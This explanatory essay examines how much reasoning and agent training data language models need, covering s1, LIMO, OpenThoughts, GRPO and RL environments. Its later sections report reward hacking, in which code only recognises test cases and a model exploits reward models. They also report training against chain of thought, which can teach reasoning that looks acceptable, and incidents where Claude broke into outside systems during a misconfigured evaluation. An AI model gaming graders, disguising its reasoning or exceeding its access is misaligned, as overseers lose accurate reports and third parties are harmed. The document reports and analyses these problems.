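The two "before" columns describe the same model, but their AIME scores differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most likely answer to each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 random attempts. When two training sets differ by only a few points on AIME, the gap may therefore come from the scoring method rather than the data.

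Ye and colleagues also trained the same model on two much larger sets. It averaged 58.3% over ten tests after training on 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and 32.3% after training on 100,000 problems from a collection called NuminaMath. LIMO, trained on 817 examples, averaged 72.8%. The paper's headline gain of 40.5 points is the gap between LIMO and the NuminaMath model. This comparison makes LIMO's gain look larger, because training on NuminaMath lowered the model's average from 49.9%. LIMO's gain over the starting model is 22.9 points, which is still very large for so few examples.

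Two smaller experiments in the same study help show where the gain came from. In one, which used a single set of 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems changed. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5%, about 16 points more than training on 500 easy ones. Even the easy problems raised the score far above the model's starting 16.5%, so much of the gain must have come from exposure to R1's way of working, regardless of the problems' difficulty.

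The fine-tuned model writes longer answers, which use more inference compute, but the extra compute alone does not explain its better results. When Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the majority vote, it still did not match the fine-tuned model.

### Where more data kept helping

In *OpenThoughts*, the largest published set of experiments on this kind of data, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found instead that more examples gave better results. They ran more than 1,000 controlled comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, changing one stage of the data pipeline at a time and scoring each version on mathematics, code and science. Scores rose steadily as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, and the model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged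 55.3% over twelve tests, against 24.0% for the starting model. At the sizes compared, training the same starting model on their data also produced higher scores than training it on the LIMO set or a revised s1 set.

The project's successive releases separate quantity from quality fairly well:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
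| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Both more data and better data helped raise the AIME score. Between the first two releases, the team mostly added more questions from the same kinds of source, and the score doubled. Between the last two, the set grew by only a fifth, but the team chose its questions better and used a better teacher model, and the score rose by another 14.6 points.

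The size of the model being fine-tuned may explain some of the disagreement with s1 and LIMO. A model with 32 billion weights probably has more to draw on than one with 7 billion, and so needs fewer examples. But the evidence at 32 billion is unsettled too, because the s1 paper gives two different AIME 2024 scores for a Qwen model of that size, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples written by R1. The score is 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in a later one. If 72.6% is correct, 800,000 examples are clearly better than 1,000, but 58.3% is about level with the 56.7% scored by the revised version of s1.

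More data also helped on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded attempts at such tasks, which raised its average over seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B was trained from the same Qwen model on 264,000 examples but averaged lower, at 40.9%. *OpenThoughts-Agent* also compared training sets of equal size. Its own set produced higher scores at every size, and those scores kept rising up to the full 100,000 attempts.

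Developers who publish the size of their reasoning and agent training sets report a very wide range:

| Model | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | SFT |
| s1 | 1,000 | SFT |
| Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B | 17,000 each | SFT |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 100,000 | SFT |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 264,000 | SFT |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | 800,000 | SFT |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | SFT |
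| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 3.9 million | SFT and reinforcement learning |

The models at the top of the table were research demonstrations. Developers who wanted the strongest possible model generally used far more data, but there is little public information about the data used to train the best models. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model with a paper of more than 50 pages, only two paragraphs of which describe the training data.

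### What makes an example useful

In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports. On selecting examples, they point out that difficulty depends on the model, so the same problem may be out of reach for one model, instructive for another and trivial for a third. A small set can work well if the model already has the skill to some degree and most of the examples are instructive for it. Larger sets are more useful when such examples are rare, or when the data has to serve several subjects or models. The review did not rerun any of the training, and its evidence comes only from what developers chose to publish.

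Harder questions made better examples in these experiments. Guha and colleagues gained about 4 points on mathematics and 6 on code over random selection by keeping questions that a language model rated as hard or answered at length. Raoof and colleagues gained about 3 points by keeping tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long responses. Having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not help.

Correct answers matter less than one would expect. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong or poor answers, and none clearly beat keeping them all. s1 likewise succeeded with a training set in which nearly half the answers were wrong. A model can evidently learn from the reasoning in an answer even when the conclusion is wrong.

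Findings on the value of diversity conflict. Diversity was essential in s1's filter, but Guha and colleagues got their best results with only one or two sources of questions per subject. For code, mixing 16 sources scored about 5 points lower than using the best two. Raoof and colleagues found that four to eight sources worked best for small sets, but they had to add more when they scaled up because the top few gave diminishing returns. The best amount of variety seems to depend on how good the next source is and how far the developer has already used up the first ones.

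*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, March 2026) tries to explain why SFT seems to favour few, hard examples while reinforcement learning needs many. It analyses a much simpler task than language. Each input is a row of numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of those numbers. The model is given example inputs and outputs and has to work out the weights. Pre-training covers some directions in the space of inputs well and others poorly, and post-training has to improve the model on the poorly covered directions without making it worse on the others.

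In Javanmard and colleagues' version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees the correct intermediate steps. The fine-tuned solution replaces the pre-trained one in every direction the new examples cover and leaves the rest alone. The best examples therefore lie purely in the weak directions, which pre-training covered poorly. The pre-trained model makes its largest errors on these examples, so they count as hard. Real examples usually also touch directions that pre-training covered well, where an estimate from a few examples overwrites a better one from a great many. Javanmard and colleagues call this interference. As the number of examples grows, the error first falls because the model is learning the weak directions, then rises because interference spreads.

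In one version of reinforcement learning, the model takes several steps but is trained only on whether its final answer is right. Each step multiplies the remaining error by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, eight steps leave 0.4% of the error, and the final answer gives almost no signal for further improvement. If the factor is 1.5, eight steps make the error about 26 times as large, and training is stable only with very small updates. Training on outcomes therefore needs many updates and a lot of data, and it works best on tasks the model has already partly learned.

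Javanmard and colleagues confirmed both patterns by training a network with 9.5 million weights on the same task. They caution that their stand-in for reinforcement learning leaves out rollouts, in which a model samples its own attempts. The theory also does not predict where the turning point lies for a real language model. Interference looks like the reason NuminaMath harmed Qwen, but s1's full set of 59,000 examples did no harm, and the OpenThoughts scores were still rising at 1.2 million. The theory does offer a reason why the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

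### The teacher's share of the gain

Almost all the reasoning examples in these studies came from a stronger "teacher" model, so one could say that the fine-tuning only copied an existing capability. The choice of teacher makes a large difference. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, which raised the score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 50.0%. When Guha and colleagues changed the teacher for their code questions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B to Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student's average score fell from 44.2% to 29.0%.

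However, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Raoof and colleagues saw the same thing with agent tasks. If the student were only absorbing its teacher's ability, the stronger teacher should have produced the better student. The way the teacher writes out its reasoning clearly matters too, and Li and colleagues list some of what a student can learn from it: how to break a problem into parts, when to express doubt, how to use tools and when to stop. LIMA's examples also came from people rather than from a model.

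This reply is only partly convincing. The revised s1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, still below the 79.8% that its teacher, R1, had already reached at another lab's much greater expense.

A lab that already has the best model has no stronger one to learn from. It can pay experts to write examples, or it can train its own teacher models. According to Lambert, several developers now train their own teachers. They give a model basic SFT, then use more SFT and reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists in different domains. Finally, they distil the specialists into a single model, which generates its own attempts and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were both trained this way. The distillation passes on capability that the lab first had to produce by more expensive means. For the frontier, then, s1 and LIMO mostly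 show how cheaply a capability can be passed on after another model has acquired it.

### What the base model had already seen

Another possibility is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. The AIME 2024 problems were on the web for months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every fine-tuning question that shared a run of eight words with a test question, but this filter misses reworded problems and removes nothing from the 18 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

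Later contests provide a better check, since the 2025 AIME took place after Qwen2.5 came out. The original s1 fell steeply, from 50.0% on the 2024 problems to 26.7% on the 2025 ones, but the revised s1, with the same base model and questions, fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%, and LIMO fell from 56.3% to 44.6%. If most of the 2024 scores came from problems the base model had memorised, all three should have fallen steeply. Fine-tuning also raised OpenThinker3-7B's score from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, and from 2.0% to 42.7% on a Harvard–MIT contest of February 2025. Leaked test problems may have inflated some of the 2024 scores, but they cannot explain gains of this size on problems that did not exist when Alibaba trained the model.

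A milder objection is that the model had already seen many *similar* problems, which nobody disputes. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason in pre-training and that their examples merely activated this ability, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result the same way. Ye and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on LIMO's 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. They attribute the difference to the richer mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pre-training data. Alibaba had also improved its post-training between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corpus. Still, the same examples were far less effective on the weaker model, which suggests that some of the credit for the gain belongs to the model's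 earlier training.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Mathematics contests are convenient tests because their answers are short and easy to check, but few people need a model to solve contest problems. How well the gains carry over to other work depends a good deal on how similar that work is to contest mathematics. LIMO's training problems contained no Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese graduate entrance exam rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, it gained only 3.7 points.

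In the OpenThoughts experiments, training a model on 31,600 examples from the best mathematics source raised its science average from about 29% to 46% but lowered its code average from about 17% to 12%. Code scores improved only when the team trained on code. Even after training on the final set of 1.2 million examples, which covered mathematics, science and code, the model's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. That test depends heavily on specialised knowledge, which worked solutions to other problems do not supply.

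The agent results are the best evidence against the objection that the gains are narrow. Raoof and colleagues did not look at five of their seven benchmarks until they had finished designing the training set. On one of these, which simulates work with medical records, the score rose from 6.8% to 47.8%, and on another, which has financial research tasks, it rose from 9.3% to 44.0%. The very low starting scores suggest that some of the gain came from learning how to operate as an agent at all, which is still useful.

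Achieving this breadth took 100,000 examples from many sources, because each source taught fairly specific skills. A model trained on tasks built around software bugs scored 32.3% on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairing real programs, but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests working at a computer's command line. Training on questions from a forum for experienced computer users gave 13.3% on the first test and 10.9% on the second. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out one skill in a strong model, but a product needs hundreds of skills, which is probably the main reason developers' own training sets are so much larger than LIMO or s1.

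## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked

The claim's second premise is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces larger gains than training on a good set of example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to tell whether an answer is right. For many tasks, that is far easier to supply than an answer worth copying, and it lets a model improve where no better teacher exists.

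### From a prompt to a change in the weights

One round of RLVR has five steps:

1. Take a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, from the training set.
2. Have the model attempt it several times. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. Run the grader on every rollout. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
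4. Compare each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Shift the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most open projects have since adopted. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, it sets:

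advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so:

advantage of a right attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

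The eight advantages add up to zero, and each right attempt gets three times as strong a push as each wrong one. GRPO pushes hardest on whichever outcome was less common for that problem. If the model had been right seven times out of eight, each right attempt would have had an advantage of +0.38 and the single failure −2.65.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong halfway and then recovers, the update reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. Training has to average over many rollouts to separate the steps that lead to right answers from those that merely accompany them.

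The method keeps each update small through clipping and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Clipping compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and removes the incentive to change it beyond a set limit. DeepSeek kept the drift penalty light and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

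GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. On command-line tasks, PPO did better with 128 rollouts per update, but GRPO matched it with 2,048. A critic can therefore replace some of the rollouts, which helps when compute is scarce, but a lab that has enough compute for large batches loses little by doing without one.

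### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The problem has then taught the model nothing, although the lab has paid for eight attempts. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is:

chance of a useful group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

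| Chance of solving the problem | Useful groups, 16 attempts | Useful groups, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 92% |

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, and SemiAnalysis says the number can range from a few to hundreds. Extra attempts can make a slightly too difficult problem useful for training, so compute can partly make up for badly chosen tasks. But this takes a lot of compute. At a 0.1% success rate, even 256 attempts give the model something to learn from less than a quarter of the time.

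The remedy that needs less compute is to choose better problems. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops every group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed. For Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, the developers estimated each problem's difficulty by testing it on versions of the model they meant to train. Such estimates change with the number of attempts and the length allowed for each, so Li and colleagues recommend publishing them with a date and the name of the base model.

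The right set of problems also changes during training. A problem that the model solves one time in ten at the start is nearly ideal, but it becomes useless once the model solves it every time. The developer then needs harder problems that can still be graded reliably. Choosing problems is therefore a form of data curation, even though nobody writes answers for the model to copy.

### DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1

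Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-documented large run in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of which are active for any one token. For R1-Zero, they used no example answers. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, and they rewarded only correct answers and correctly placed tags.

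| Type of prompt | Number | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000 | Whether the program passes its tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Choice among four to eight options |
| Logic | 15,000 | Option or number |
| General requests (R1 only) | 66,000 | Score from reward models |

The published settings imply a pool of about 208,000 questions for R1-Zero, but the four reasoning categories add up to 80,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with a pre-training corpus.

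The team put a good deal of work into making the questions checkable, rather than into writing example answers. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. It collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that do not publish their test cases, so it had an older DeepSeek model write programs to generate candidate tests. It threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and, from the rest, kept only those that caught known wrong solutions.

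In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer of 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model began to go back over its own work, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its solutions also grew longer throughout, so part of the gain came from using more inference compute. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

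R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added SFT before and between two rounds of reinforcement learning, and published scores for each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | Aider (editing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 12.2% |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 6.7% |
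| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 25.6% |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 44.8% |
| After a final, mixed round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone came within two points of the finished model on mathematics and beat it on science. Instruction following and code editing also required training on the example answers. These results support the premise for reasoning, where right answers are easy to recognise, but much less clearly for a product's other tasks.

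In this pipeline, reinforcement learning produced much of the high-quality SFT data. The few thousand examples that brought the model to 59.0% in the second row were made from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which people and another model then tidied up, so that score does not reflect curation alone. About 600,000 of the later 800,000 examples also came from running a reinforcement-trained model on many prompts and keeping the correct answers.

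DeepSeek reported that it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at that work. For general requests, it used reward models to grade the answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit the reward models' weaknesses when trained with them for longer.

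### Training on a single problem

R1-Zero was trained on 80,000 prompts, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested training on just one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, on a problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The answer key gave 12.8, slightly above the correct value of about 12.7.

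The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a larger set of about 1,200 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

Although the training run used a single prompt, each batch held 128 copies of it with eight attempts at each, so a thousand steps took about a million attempts. Within about 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps.

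In a later version of the paper, the team calculated that all but 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500 came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. In another experiment, they removed the reward and trained the model only to make its output more varied, which still raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Training on one example improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, by only a few points.

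### Wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) pushed the same question further in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary problems but changed what earned a reward. The gains on MATH-500 were:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
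| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: rewards at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's existing probability, so it favours tokens that are already likely. Random rewards are as likely to favour a bad attempt as a good one, so the advantages should cancel out over many updates, leaving only the slight bias from clipping. That bias strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the clipping, the gain disappeared.

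Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, and it is more accurate when it does, even though it cannot run the code. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no comparable tendency to strengthen, and spurious rewards often failed to improve them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another reason to distrust these scores. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it could not do this for any problem in a test published after the model. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only correct rewards helped.

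These experiments suggest that when a model already has a skill but uses it too seldom, almost any training that makes its usual behaviour more consistent will raise its score, whatever the prompts or rewards. An accurate grader is still necessary when the model has to find out which of its attempts are right. The results also weaken a large body of research on RLVR data, because so much of it used Qwen models and mathematics tests. A paper that reports a gain from a clever selection of problems should show that random rewards do not produce the same gain, preferably on more than one family of models.

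R1-Zero had no random-reward control either. Still, formatting and latent habits are unlikely to explain most of its 62-point rise on AIME, or a programming contest rating above 80% of human competitors. A separate question is whether such gains are new ability or better access to old ability. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

### How much is data and how much is compute

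RLVR needs few prompts but processes many tokens, because the model writes nearly all the text it learns from. R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million rollouts. The examples that DeepSeek later collected from R1's training averaged about 5,400 tokens, and at that length the rollouts would total about 29 billion tokens. The mathematics, science and logic prompts together contain about 13 million. On this rough estimate, the model wrote some 2,000 tokens for every one that DeepSeek supplied, excluding the code prompts, whose length DeepSeek did not give.

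The published settings also put a ceiling on the compute. If every rollout had run to its length limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens. Allowing 10 FLOP per active weight per token for writing the rollouts, comparing them with the reference copy and training on them gives:

10 × 37 billion × 211 billion ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

Relating each token to a long preceding text might double this. Pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used at most around 5% as much. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, close to others' estimate of a fifth of pre-training compute. Unless R1's reinforcement learning used far more compute than R1-Zero's, those figures are several times too high, and reinforcement learning gained correspondingly more per FLOP than they imply.

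Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, uses R1 to argue that the supply of tasks is still very small. It counts roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, or about six years of continuous human work at five minutes each. That number probably comes from the 600,000 SFT examples on reasoning, since DeepSeek lists only 26,000 mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning. At that rate, all 80,000 reasoning prompts would take about nine months, which strengthens Mechanize's point. Mechanize estimates that using as much compute for reinforcement learning as frontier labs use for pre-training would require tasks equal to about 10,000 years of human work.

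Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit recent gains to growing reinforcement-learning (RL) compute. They say OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of progress came only from post-training and more RL compute. If they are right about the base model, this progress is strong evidence for post-training over pre-training. It is weaker evidence for data over compute, although they also describe a steady supply of new tasks as the main difficulty in scaling up RL.

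Compute and tasks are hard to separate as inputs because each is worth little without the other. Compute is wasted on problems that the model always or never solves, and the model learns nothing from even a perfect problem until it has attempted it many times. If a long agent rollout costs between $0.10 and $1, and a hard task needs 100 to 1,000 of them, training on that task costs between $10 and $1,000. It is then reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task well, and more if several models can use it.

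### What an RL environment contains

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer key. To learn office work or programming, a model has to act on something and see what happens, so the training data takes the form of a working piece of software. A typical RL environment has:

- a prompt that states the task,
- a starting state, such as a code repository with a bug or an inbox full of messages,
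- tools with which the model can act, such as clicking, typing or running commands,
- a grader that inspects the result.

One example would be a copy of a food-delivery website. The prompt asks for a particular meal at a particular address, the model clicks through the site, and the grader checks whether the right order went through. Developers run the software in sealed containers so thousands of copies can operate at once without affecting each other. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000.

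Coding environments are in the greatest demand, and people can build them largely automatically. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software) from 30,000 public GitHub repositories. Its pipeline kept changes that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program. Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after the human programmer's change. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and every test that had passed still passed. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pool.

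SWE-smith gets more tasks out of each repository by adding bugs to working code. A language model inserts subtle errors or undoes past fixes, and simple programs make changes such as swapping the two branches of a condition. A bug qualifies if it breaks at least one existing test. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Private code is also a valuable source of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their repositories.

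### Who builds environments, and what they cost

By January 2026 more than 35 companies were selling RL environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some specialise in copies of websites, which cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. Others imitate workplace software such as Slack, Gmail or Salesforce, or combine several programs so that, for instance, a colleague can message the model to change the plan halfway through a coding task.

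Software engineers build the setting, but they rarely know what a good tax return or a sound diagnosis looks like, so the labs hire accountants, doctors and lawyers through firms such as Surge and Mercor. These experts design tasks, write expected solutions and draw up rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking work that has no single right answer. The labs still mostly buy human-written rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them.

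Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter. That would pay for 50,000 copied websites at $20,000 each, so Anthropic presumably wanted much more elaborate environments. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new company's first customer. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google has less need to buy environments because it owns Docs, Sheets, Maps and other products that its models could practise on.

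A lab that buys a copy of a website to use as an RL environment can reuse it to train later models, which lowers the cost per model. The lab can also keep the records of earlier attempts and use them in mid-training, so that text one model produced in an RL environment helps to pre-train the next.

Like spending on human-written data, these sums show only what the labs expect to gain, and the people with the most detailed figures are mostly buyers or sellers.

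### When an environment is faulty

A faulty grader can do more damage than a faulty example in an SFT set, because the example is only one among many, while training pushes the model toward whatever the grader rewards. Li and colleagues note that rule-based graders can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, and that superficial features of an answer can sway a model acting as judge. If two of eight attempts are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one of them, that attempt's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38, and the update makes a correct solution less likely.

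Graders that accept wrong work are more dangerous. If a task is too hard for the model, but one attempt in eight passes the tests through a trick, such as code that only recognises the test cases, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the model cannot otherwise solve. As labs move to harder tasks, they need graders that are harder to fool.

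Another kind of fault is letting the grader see a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses cases in which Anthropic did this. Labs try to avoid it because a model can learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. The essay suggests, explicitly as speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

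In December 2026 Anthropic said that it runs thousands of environments and that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents. Four incidents it had already reported began in cybersecurity evaluations, which have the same parts as training environments but are used to test models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found no other cases as serious.

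The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A reward that depends only on task success could plausibly encourage the second fault, because it gives the model no reason to stop at a boundary that the grader does not check.

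## Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what was there

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 by 62 points, but its base model may already have been able to solve many of those problems on a lucky attempt. If so, reinforcement learning only made an existing ability reliable, which would weaken the claim that pre-training alone would not have produced these gains.

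### How to tell the two apart

Training elicits an ability if the model could already do the task occasionally, and adds one if the model could not do it before. To test which has happened, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if it adds at least one problem to this set.

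If this test is taken literally, no training could pass it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token some probability, so every correct solution of finite length has some probability. Even a network with random weights would eventually write any such solution. Wu and colleagues therefore call a problem accessible only if the chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold is a convention, so two people who set it differently can disagree about whether the same model has gained an ability.

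In practice, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time would usually fail it on a benchmark, but over 100 attempts it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | pass@10,000 |
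|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This test becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts and would score 63% at pass@1,000. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess. A model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem, because zero successes in n attempts shows only that its success rate is probably below about 3/n, or 2.3% for 128 attempts.

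Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training only brings out existing ability is best known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name from the LIMA study, which fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which style of answer to use. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

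*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on training sets of increasing size. Accuracy on mathematics, code and multi-step questions rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, and this showed that formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

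They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and it scored 14.7% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. When they fine-tuned it on 1,000 such problems instead, it scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged both models' answers to the same questions, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time.

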